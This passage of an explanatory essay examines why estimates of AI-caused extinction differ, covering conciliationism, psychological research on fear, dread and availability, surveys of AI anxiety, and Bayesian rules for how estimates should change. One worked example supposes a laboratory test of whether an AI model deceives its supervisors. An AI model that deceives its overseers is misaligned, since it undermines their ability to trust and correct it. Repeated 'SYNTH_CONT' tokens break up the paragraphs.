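Philosophers have long disagreed about what to do when someone equally informed and capable reaches a different conclusion. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less sure of their answer until they check. Conciliationists apply this rule to disagreements in general, so they think the concerned group and the sceptics should each move a long way towards the other.

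Thomas Kelly, who defends a more steadfast view, argues that the evidence still counts when people disagree. If one person reasoned well and the other badly, the one who reasoned well should not have to change their view as much. Critics also point out that philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so by its own rule a conciliationist should be less confident in it.

In another version of Christensen's example, the friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, so it is reasonable to conclude that the friend has made a mistake. AI sceptics may find an estimate of 20% just as absurd, and concerned researchers may feel the same about 0.12%. But both friends accept that a share can't be more than the bill, and the two camps have no such agreed limit for AI.

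Many conciliationists therefore say that people should judge an opponent's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed question. Neither FRI group can easily dismiss the other by this test, since specialists and superforecasters in the tournament were about equally accurate on short-range questions. It is less clear that they are equally reliable on extinction. The specialists knew more about AI and the superforecasters had better general forecasting records, and nobody knows which matters more for predicting an unprecedented event.

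The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start with the same credences cannot go on disagreeing once their current credences are common knowledge between them. The economist Philip Trammell points out that private information doesn't explain a lasting public disagreement, because if Ana thinks Ben is as rational as she is, she should treat his continued disagreement as evidence that he knows something she doesn't and adjust her credence. FRI's participants didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they started from different reference classes and probably didn't regard each other as perfectly rational.

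If everyone in a field moved towards everyone else's estimates, the estimates would cluster, and an outsider could easily mistake the cluster for many independent judgements. To prevent this mistake, Clarke suggests that people say whom they are deferring to and how. A forecaster can also give two figures, one based on the arguments alone and one that takes other people's views into account. A commenter on his post warned that this is hard to keep up because the two figures tend to blend over time.

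## Fear, vividness and temperament

Two people can hear the same arguments, trust the same experts and still give different estimates of P(doom), because one of them finds AI more frightening. Psychologists have studied how feelings affect judgements of risk since the 1970s. Most of their experiments concern ordinary hazards such as nuclear power, disease and crime, so applying them to AI catastrophe takes some guesswork, but they suggest that feelings can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

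### How a feeling becomes an estimate

Dangerous activities tend to be useful, since few people would keep doing something risky that brought them no benefit. Yet people who think an activity is very useful usually also think it is fairly safe. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues explained this with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the usefulness and the risk of something by how much they like or dislike it overall.

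Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea in experiments published in 2000. Participants who read only about the large benefits of a technology such as nuclear power tended to rate it as less risky afterwards. Information about the risks alone shifted people's view of the benefits in the same way. In another experiment, the tendency to pair high benefit with low risk grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly, as one would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have no time to think.

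A researcher who is excited about what AI could do for medicine may therefore give a lower P(doom), although the chance of curing a disease is no evidence about the chance of losing control of AI. A translator who has lost work to AI may give a higher one. People who build their estimate step by step are probably less swayed by feeling, but even Carlsmith's estimate shifted with his mood.

Feelings that have nothing to do with AI could also affect estimates of AI risk. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported in 1983 that people who had just read an account of one person's death gave higher estimates of how often many other misfortunes happen, even unrelated ones. A happy story lowered the estimates by a similar amount. This might help explain why the forecasters in FRI's tournament who feared AI most also tended to fear other catastrophes, though careful thought can produce the same pattern.

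Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they have opposite effects on estimates of risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted some people in a national sample of 973 Americans to dwell on their fear and others to dwell on their anger. The fearful group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group. Coxon's accusation against the AI companies could provoke either emotion, so it could raise or lower a reader's estimate.

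Feelings also respond weakly to probability. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. For a possible $20 loss, the typical answer rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. Someone who is horrified by extinction may feel much the same about a 1% chance and a 50% chance. If she then chooses a number that matches her horror, we will learn little from it about how likely she thinks extinction is.

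### Dread and the unfamiliar

In the late 1970s Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first. Professional risk assessors put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The professionals' ranking closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The students and League members estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but they thought an accident could be a disaster.

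Slovic later found that two qualities account for much of how people rate hazards. One is dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by scientists. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was. Extinction by AI would score near the top on both.

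The League members' answers are a reason to be cautious about polls on AI, because a person who calls extinction "very likely" may mean that it would be terrible and that nobody seems to be in control. Axios reported in September 2026 that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear figures like Hubinger's as a safety alarm. It compared them to a Boeing safety chief announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Alarm is a reasonable reaction to a 10% chance of such an event. But dread is a response to how bad the outcome would be, so it can't help anyone decide whether the right figure is 10% or 0.1%.

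### What comes easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In an experiment published in 1973, they read out lists of 39 names. One list had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and another had the sexes reversed. Of 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

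Availability can lower an estimate too. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the vague ones thought themselves less likely to.

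How easily people can picture an AI takeover may affect how likely they think it is, though it isn't evidence of the actual risk. Films have made killer robots familiar, but the scenarios that specialists take seriously involve machines that act faster than people can follow, and nobody has lived through anything similar. People who have read a dozen detailed scenarios can quickly recall one, while someone who tries to imagine a takeover and gets stuck may take the difficulty as a sign that it couldn't happen.

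Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the public responds to harms it can picture. They note that web searches about AI regulation stayed near zero through several famous warnings of extinction, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about individual victims raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The experiment measured concern about AI risks in general, so it doesn't show how much a vivid story would change anyone's P(doom).

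### What holds an estimate down

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports, especially for oneself. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates'. On average they thought themselves more likely than others to own a home and less likely to have a drinking problem, which can't be true of a whole class on average. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who were told how often misfortunes such as cancer occur changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Other psychologists have argued that a statistical artefact could produce this pattern.

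Weinstein's form of optimism bias doesn't fit extinction, since nobody can expect to be luckier than average in an event that kills everyone. Many people are also gloomier about the world than about their own lives. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, in which 43% were more worried about AI's effects on society than on themselves and 2.4% were more worried about its effects on themselves. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay, uses Sharot's work on this gap to suggest that a general foreboding about the future explains why some eminent researchers give high estimates. Extinction is both a personal and a social event, so people could apply either attitude to it.

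Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual even after a warning. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed in 1968 that other people's calm encourages it. They had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it. When two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only 10% of students did. An AI researcher whose colleagues carry on as normal is in a similar position, and her own calm then reassures them. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found in 1975 that people also underestimate exponential growth when they extend a trend by eye. This would make rapid AI progress seem further off than it is.

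Scope insensitivity means that people's concern hardly grows with the size of a problem. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, three groups said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. This bias affects how much people care about an outcome, so it shouldn't change a carefully calculated P(doom). It could lower the estimate of someone who judges likelihood by how strongly they feel, because eight billion deaths may feel little worse than a few thousand. More often, it probably doesn't change the estimate but makes people do less about the risk.

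### Avoiding an unwelcome conclusion

Some people keep their estimate low, or avoid forming one, because they don't want to face what a high one would require of them. Gowers wrote in October 2026 that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about extinction by AI. He feared that if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of it within five years, he wouldn't be able to look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face unless he was making a big effort to reduce the risk. For the same reason, he never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. He went on eating meat, feeling only slightly uncomfortable.

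Gowers got past this resistance after he agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had also been putting off, within 24 hours. Until then, he had avoided the question rather than examining it and settling on a low number. He still describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

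Yoshua Bengio had a personal reason to avoid the subject, because the danger came from his own field. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asks why researchers who are generally rational and share humane values disagree so strongly about existential risk. He writes that for most of his career he gave no thought to the harmful uses of his research, because its results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He now thinks this was "wrong and short-sighted", and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

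The distance Bengio mentions was a reasonable ground for his neglect when machines could barely recognise a cat. His account doesn't make clear how much of that neglect came from the evidence of the time and how much from not wanting to know, and people are poor judges of their own past motives. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him on how hard it is to realise that work he had thought would be good for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". That difficulty gives every researcher who builds AI some incentive to keep their P(doom) low.

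Wishes can also push estimates up. Someone who has given up a career to work on AI safety might be embarrassed to find that the danger was small. But Bengio wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Wishful thinking can't easily explain why he remains worried, although that doesn't make him right.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain avoidance more generally through terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and dismiss the message. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. This result fits the theory, but people may simply think job losses are more likely than extinction. A replication by 21 laboratories, published in 2022, also failed to reproduce one of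 the theory's standard experiments. The huge audience for Coxon's post suggests that warnings of death can hold the public's attention, at least briefly.

### Temperament in the public and among specialists

Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 US adults in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). People who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and upset) took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact, while those who were sociable, agreeable or familiar with technology took a more favourable one.

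These are attitudes, and someone who intensely dislikes AI can still think a takeover very unlikely. Public opinion has also changed since 2023. According to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial y por qué preocupa* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Personalities don't change that much in five years, so most of the rise must have other causes.

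Broader beliefs about how the world will end also matter. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies and then surveyed 1,409 Americans of various religions and none. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. The questionnaire measures five dimensions:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
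- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will be good or bad in the end

In a study by Billet and colleagues, each participant judged one of five kinds of global risk, such as environmental or technological ones. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near saw the risk as more severe and were readier to support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget. People who thought humans would cause the end also perceived more risk. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which Billet and colleagues found puzzling. The patterns held after the researchers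 controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

About 280 people judged the technological category, and AI was only one example within it, so this is weak evidence about AI in particular. It does suggest that some people who tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity may already expect the world to end soon, and that AI may be only the cause the pollster named.

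None of these correlations shows what drives specialists' estimates, partly because they are small. In Travis M.'s survey, age, sex, education, politics, income, religion and self-rated knowledge of AI together explained 8% of the variation in concern, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that engineering students' P(doom) estimates split sharply into low and high, and that the split correlated with socioeconomic status but not with gender or department.

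Specialists also know far more about the subject. A person who has never read an argument about AI has little more than general feelings to go on, whereas someone like Carlsmith has a view on each premise. Temperament could affect who becomes a specialist without affecting anyone's estimate. Suppose that anxious people are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, but that anxious and calm people who study the arguments reach the same numbers. A survey of the field would find many anxious people with high estimates, but anxiety would not have produced those estimates. Someone would have to measure the temperament of FRI's participants to learn whether it separates the concerned ones from the sceptics.

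### What extinction messages change

Critics fear that presenting AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of control distracts people from the harms it already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none.

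The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Even after reading them, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. In one experiment the catastrophe headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the next experiment. So worrying more about catastrophe doesn't seem to make individual readers worry less about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that funding and regulators' attention could still shift from present harms to speculative ones, which a survey of readers can't measure.

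The effect on P(doom) is less clear, because people can rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking a catastrophe more probable. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the result for whether humans would lose control was inconclusive. The sample was small, and the statements about control were different before and after the reading. Even so, general feeling about AI changed more clearly than the belief most relevant to doom, which is roughly what the affect heuristic would predict.

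The Harvard audience raised its estimates and became more confident in them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little about the subject. Greg Kestin, who moderated the event, and Soares, who spoke at it, wrote the paper and see the increase as a sign of genuine belief updating. But an hour with one advocate, even one who faces objections, is a weak reason to become much more certain about such a contested question. The newcomers may have mistaken a clear and memorable story for a well-supported one, and the study had no control group, so we can't tell whether they did.

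People may want AI regulation even if they don't fear extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six government measures, including testing by a federal department and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

### Believing a number and feeling it

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 Americans in an October 2025 YouGov poll thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Evidently, most people who expect AI to destroy humanity don't act on that belief.

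Some of them probably don't believe it strongly, since ticking a box commits them to nothing. Others may believe it without feeling it. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to a charity after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions. Those who read both gave $1.43. A P(doom) is a statistic about everyone, but Gowers connected the risk to one person when he thought of his grandson.

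Staying calm can be reasonable for someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% and can do nothing to change it, because dread wouldn't help. Expecting something good afterwards can also keep people calm. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. But someone who gives the same 20% estimate and never thinks about AI, yet would pay almost anything to avoid a 20% chance of dying in surgery, may not really believe her estimate. Carlsmith has described a similar gap between his gut and his abstract beliefs.

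Others do come to feel the danger, sometimes suddenly. Bengio told TIME that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, and that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust intellectually and emotionally. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom, and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for days. She compared it to a thorn in a shoe that keeps pricking whatever else she is doing. She said her mind tells her that going over the danger will somehow keep her safe.

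When the therapist Rachel Wood asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI, about half said yes. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who compared this anxiety to depression over climate change, in which action feels futile. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments, lists existential distress among the harms that AI does to users. This distress includes panic and chronic stress set off by talk of existential threats. These reports show that the distress exists, but they don't measure how common it is. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, said that most anguish about AI concerns more immediate matters, such as work.

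*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, treats fear of AI catastrophe as one of five kinds of AI anxiety and as a stress response, not a separate diagnosis. Jo advises clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. This is much harder when a patient fears extinction than when she fears that a chatbot is spying on her, because the specialists a clinician might consult about extinction give estimates of its probability that differ by a factor of more than 100.

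A clinician can still treat the effects of the fear, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and thoughts of suicide, without deciding whether it is accurate. Jo's suggestions include cognitive and behavioural techniques, help with accepting uncertainty, and rebuilding contact with other people. The New Hampshire woman's therapist helped her by reminding her that some things were out of her control. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), the therapist Jenny Matthews advises people to limit how much they read about AI, and Justin Matthews, also a therapist, advises them not to research it out of fear. This advice is probably good for their health, but people who stop reading while frightened will also miss any news that should have lowered their estimates.

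### Whether anxiety raises the estimate or follows from it

Experiments show that feelings can change estimates of risk, but those by Johnson and Tversky and by Lerner and colleagues dealt with familiar risks and lasted minutes. Warnings about AI can also cause distress, as the New Hampshire case and Bengio's account suggest. Both effects could occur in the same person. A frightening article could raise her estimate, the higher estimate could make her anxious, and the anxiety could lead her to look for more frightening articles.

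Surveys that question people only once can't separate these effects. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI technology correlated with anxiety and accounted for about 12% of the variation in it. The study measured both at the same time and used a general scale for stress from technology instead of one for fear of AI. Jo concludes that evidence of a causal link between AI anxiety and psychiatric symptoms remains limited. Guingrich and Graziano's result has the same weakness. Neurotic people may judge AI more harshly, or people who dread AI may rate themselves as more anxious on a personality questionnaire.

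A better test would record people's anxiety and P(doom) over months to see which changes first. Researchers could also ask patients for their P(doom) before and after treatment for anxiety. If anxiety inflates the estimate, successful treatment should lower it, whereas if the estimate causes the anxiety, patients should feel better while their estimates stay about the same. No one seems to have published such a test on patients or AI researchers. Until someone does, neither a worried person's anxiety nor a sceptic's calm is good evidence of how they arrived at their number. It is a separate question whether a number that came from fear or wishful thinking would be discredited by that.

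## What the rules of probability allow a changing estimate to do

Probability theory rules out some combinations of a person's current P(doom) and what she expects her later estimates to be, but it doesn't determine what number she should start with. These limits apply equally to low and high estimates, whether they came from argument, deference or fear.

### Why later estimates must average out to today's

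The rule for revising a credence on new evidence comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Lena used this rule when she doubled her odds on meeting someone who feared a catastrophe.

Suppose Nora's P(doom) is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a laboratory is about to test whether a new AI model deceives its supervisors. She thinks the test has a 60% chance of finding deception if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. Finding deception would have a likelihood ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%), so her odds would rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. A clean result would have a likelihood ratio of one half (40% divided by 80%), so her odds would fall to 1 to 18, or about 5.3%.

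Before the test, Nora thinks the chance of a finding is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 24%. She therefore has a 24% chance of raising her credence to 25% and a 76% chance of lowering it to 5.3%. The probability-weighted average of these two values is 10%, her current credence.

This happens with any numbers. If we multiply the probability of a result by the probability of doom given that result, we get the probability that both occur. Exactly one result must occur, so adding these products over all the possible results gives the overall probability of doom. Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation:

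average of possible later credences = credence now

A sequence that behaves like this is called a martingale, a term from gambling theory, where it describes a player's money in a fair game. Rational credences have this property whether the evidence is one test result or a century of news, provided that the person expects to remember the evidence and respond to it rationally.

Someone's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of her possible later credences, which also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose her credence is *p*, and she thinks there is a probability *q* that it will later be at least *k* times as high. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be at least *q* × *k* × *p*. Since the average must equal *p*, *q* can't be more than 1/*k*. She can give at most a 50% chance to her credence ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance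 to it ever rising tenfold. These limits hold even without a date fixed in advance, because she can imagine freezing her estimate the moment it reaches the higher figure, and the frozen estimate must still average *p*.

| Credence today | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching 10% | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the median of FRI's sceptics) | 1.2% | 0.24% |
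| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |

Falls in an estimate have no equivalent limit. Someone at 10% can consistently expect a 60% chance of falling to 5%, as long as she also expects a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. But for people who are nearly certain of doom, the same limit applies to rises in their estimate of survival. Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom leaves 0.01% for survival, so he should think there is at most a 1% chance that his estimate of doom will ever fall to 99%.

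### Being frightened by something you expected

Someone might put P(doom) at 1% today while being 80% sure that the next AI model will be impressive and thinking that an impressive model would raise her estimate to 5%. Her estimate today should then be at least 4%, which is 80% of 5%. To be consistent, she has to raise her estimate now, become less sure that the model will be impressive, or decide that the jump to 5% would be a mistake and resolve not to make it.

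Carlsmith discussed this problem in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He noticed that each time a company released a much better AI, many people who had not been worried about existential risk became much more worried. This makes sense for people who didn't expect AI to improve so quickly, or who also learned something else, such as that experts were resigning in protest. It makes less sense for people who had expected the improvement.

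In his main example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next system will be strikingly capable. Her P(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her current P(doom) is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Her estimate will probably rise to 50% when the system arrives. This is consistent with the rules of probability because the less likely fall to 10% would be much larger.

Her estimates become inconsistent if she imagines the capable system only vaguely. Beforehand she might put doom at 20% if it arrives, which gives her 18% overall, and then jump to 50% when she sees it. Carlsmith illustrates this with a bet on a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. Today she would agree to sell the ticket for $30 if the system turns out to be strikingly capable, because she expects it to be worth only $20 to her in that case. Once the system arrives, the ticket is worth $50 to her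 and she has to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on such a ticket, but the bet shows that her two estimates conflict.

Carlsmith blames a gap between abstract belief and gut belief. Young men who go to war may know that some of their friends will die and still be unprepared for it. He noticed a similar gap in himself. In 2022 he agreed with a friend who said that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations. A few months later he saw a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation too, although the paper only confirmed what he had already accepted.

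He thinks his 2021 report on AI risk contained the same mistake. The report implied an 8% chance of catastrophe if machines came to outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion. When he pictured himself facing such machines, he expected to be much more worried than that, which was one reason he raised his estimate.

It is unclear whether a person should adjust her estimate now for fear she expects to feel later. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate on the ground. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have more data, whether meeting very powerful AI leaves him more afraid or calmer than he expected. This is the weakest step in his argument, because vivid experiences can raise an estimate without providing any evidence. The martingale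 property requires people to account now for what they expect to learn, but it offers no way to distinguish that from what they will merely feel.

The same rule applies to sceptics who are waiting for a particular signal. Suppose someone keeps his P(doom) below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for AI catastrophe. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that one will do so within ten years, and that this would raise his estimate above 1%, his estimate should already be above 0.1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

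None of this requires anyone to keep an old estimate. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who once said 0.00002% and now, after some alarming demonstrations, feels closer to 20%. By her earlier estimate, such a move had less than a one in a million chance of happening. More likely, she had not thought carefully about the earlier number. Carlsmith advises her to say "oops" and move to the new one rather than hold back to look consistent.

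### When an estimate can drift in a known direction

People often state the martingale property too strongly, as a rule that they should not be able to predict which way their credence will move. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models revise their beliefs, gives the correct formula and then draws this conclusion from it, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses similar wording. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski explains the error with the example of someone who is almost sure of a scientific law. She expects each new observation to agree with the law and make her slightly surer, but allows a small chance that a counterexample will destroy her belief. The likely direction is predictable, but the probable small rise and the unlikely large fall average out to zero.

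Carlsmith's example works the same way. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. The possible rise adds 6.4 points to the average change and the possible fall subtracts 6.4, so they cancel.

People should usually expect their estimates to move towards what they already think is true, since that is where they expect the evidence to point. A sceptic about AI catastrophe should therefore expect to become less worried over the years, and if she keeps getting more worried, she has reason to suspect that her earlier estimates were wrong. But there are exceptions. In Carlsmith's example, a woman in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. She will probably pass the one-mile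 point without seeing a sign, and her estimate of that chance will then rise to 10%, even though she still expects to survive.

Someone who expects people to build AGI and thinks it will probably turn out fine is in the same position. Each year of progress makes it less likely that AGI will never arrive, so their worry grows until AGI arrives and proves harmless. Their earlier estimates limit how much that worry can grow. The woman in the boat should go from 8% to 10%. If she goes to 50%, she must have seen something besides the missing sign, or she hadn't thought carefully about the 8%.

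A constant yearly hazard makes the estimate drift in the opposite direction. Suppose Omar thinks that from the end of 2026 there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in every year that begins without one. His estimate for the period to the end of 2050 is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4%. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, only 23 years remain, and his estimate should fall to 20.6%. If there has still been none by the end of 2040, it should be 9.6%. Each year he expects a 99% chance that his estimate will fall slightly and a 1% chance that a catastrophe will raise it to 100%.

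Omar and the person who expects AGI could both say 21% today, yet one should expect their estimate to drift down for a while and the other should expect theirs to drift up. An outsider who sees only the drift can't tell whether either of them is reasoning badly. The estimates of someone who reacts too slowly to news would also move steadily in one direction, so the drift is some evidence of slow updating, but not proof.

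A person who plans to read only alarming books about AI can guess that her P(doom) will rise. According to the martingale property, she should either raise her estimate now or discount the books as she reads them. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that people often break this rule. For instance, we know that an hour spent looking up a strange new pain on the internet will leave us more worried. Dorst argues that such shifts can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how she ought to respond to it.

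His example is a word with missing letters. If you find a word that fits, you know the puzzle has a solution. If you don't find one, there may be no solution or you may have missed it, so your credence that there is one stays near 50%. Over many puzzles, your average credence will predictably rise, even though you can expect each attempt to make you more accurate.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, defends the standard view. A commenter there argues that someone who expects a betting ticket to be worth less, on average, right after the next piece of evidence should be happy to sell it for that lower price now, so she already values it at the lower price. Dorst maintains that nobody could use bets to exploit the updates he has in mind. His account fits verbal arguments about AI fairly well, since it is often hard to know how much an argument should move you,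 and a reader may find it easier to spot the flaws on one side. It does much less to justify someone's shock at a product she fully expected.

### How much an estimate should move

Even a dramatic event may justify only a small change. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* gives the example of pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. Suppose you think the chance of such a pandemic in any decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10%, so your overall estimate is about 21%. If you learn that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, your estimate should rise to about 27.5%, and if you learn that it didn't, your estimate should fall to about 20%. The same reasoning applies to an AI accident of a kind you already expected every few years. A large change is right if the event shows that your model of the world was wrong, or if you had thought the event almost impossible.

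Many small changes can still add up. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, imagines a P(doom) that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%. For a starting credence *p* and steps of size *s*, the expected number of steps is:

*p*(1 − *p*) / *s*²

The numerator is the variance of the final result, which is 1 if doom happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each step adds *s*² to the variance, and these amounts must add up to the numerator. Starting from 50%, this gives 0.25 / 0.0001, or 2,500 steps. Starting from 20% gives 1,600, and starting from 1% gives 99.

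If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, someone who started at 50% would move their estimate by one point between four and five times a week. Kwa expects fewer moves in practice, because important news comes in clusters. He guesses that the price in an ideal betting market would move by at least a point in about half of all weeks.

The formula can also show that someone is updating too much, as one commenter concluded about himself. He said that his P(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting at 50%, he should expect about 100 moves of that size before the question is settled, or roughly ten a year if that takes a decade.

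Lawrence Chan objected that evidence need not arrive in even steps. Suppose someone at 50% thinks a catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, with no warning. Each week without one then lowers her estimate by about a tenth of a point on average, and her estimate will move by more than one point at once only if the catastrophe happens. Chan also pointed out that an average of 99 steps from 1% is misleading, because the first step has a 50% chance of reaching zero and ending the process. A few very long sequences account for most of the average.

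Kwa and Chan later agreed in a joint statement that some reasonable models imply a change of at least one point in most weeks and others don't. They also agreed that Chan's model, in which no evidence arrives before the end, almost never fits a well-informed person. They advised against trying to make one-point changes every week, because it is better to think about the problem itself than to count revisions.

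Repeated swings between the same two figures are much harder to justify. Someone whose estimate is 20% can assign at most a two in three chance to its reaching 30%. Returning from 30% to 20% means raising her credence in survival from 70% to 80%, which has at most a seven in eight chance. Ten such round trips in a row therefore have a probability below 0.5%. Similarly, no one could rationally expect to repeat Carlsmith's mood swings between 1% and 10% every few weeks.

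Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at a time, so different considerations stand out on different days. If she is right, someone whose estimate swings for this reason would probably do better to average their answers over several weeks than to trust the latest one.

### A test for too much movement

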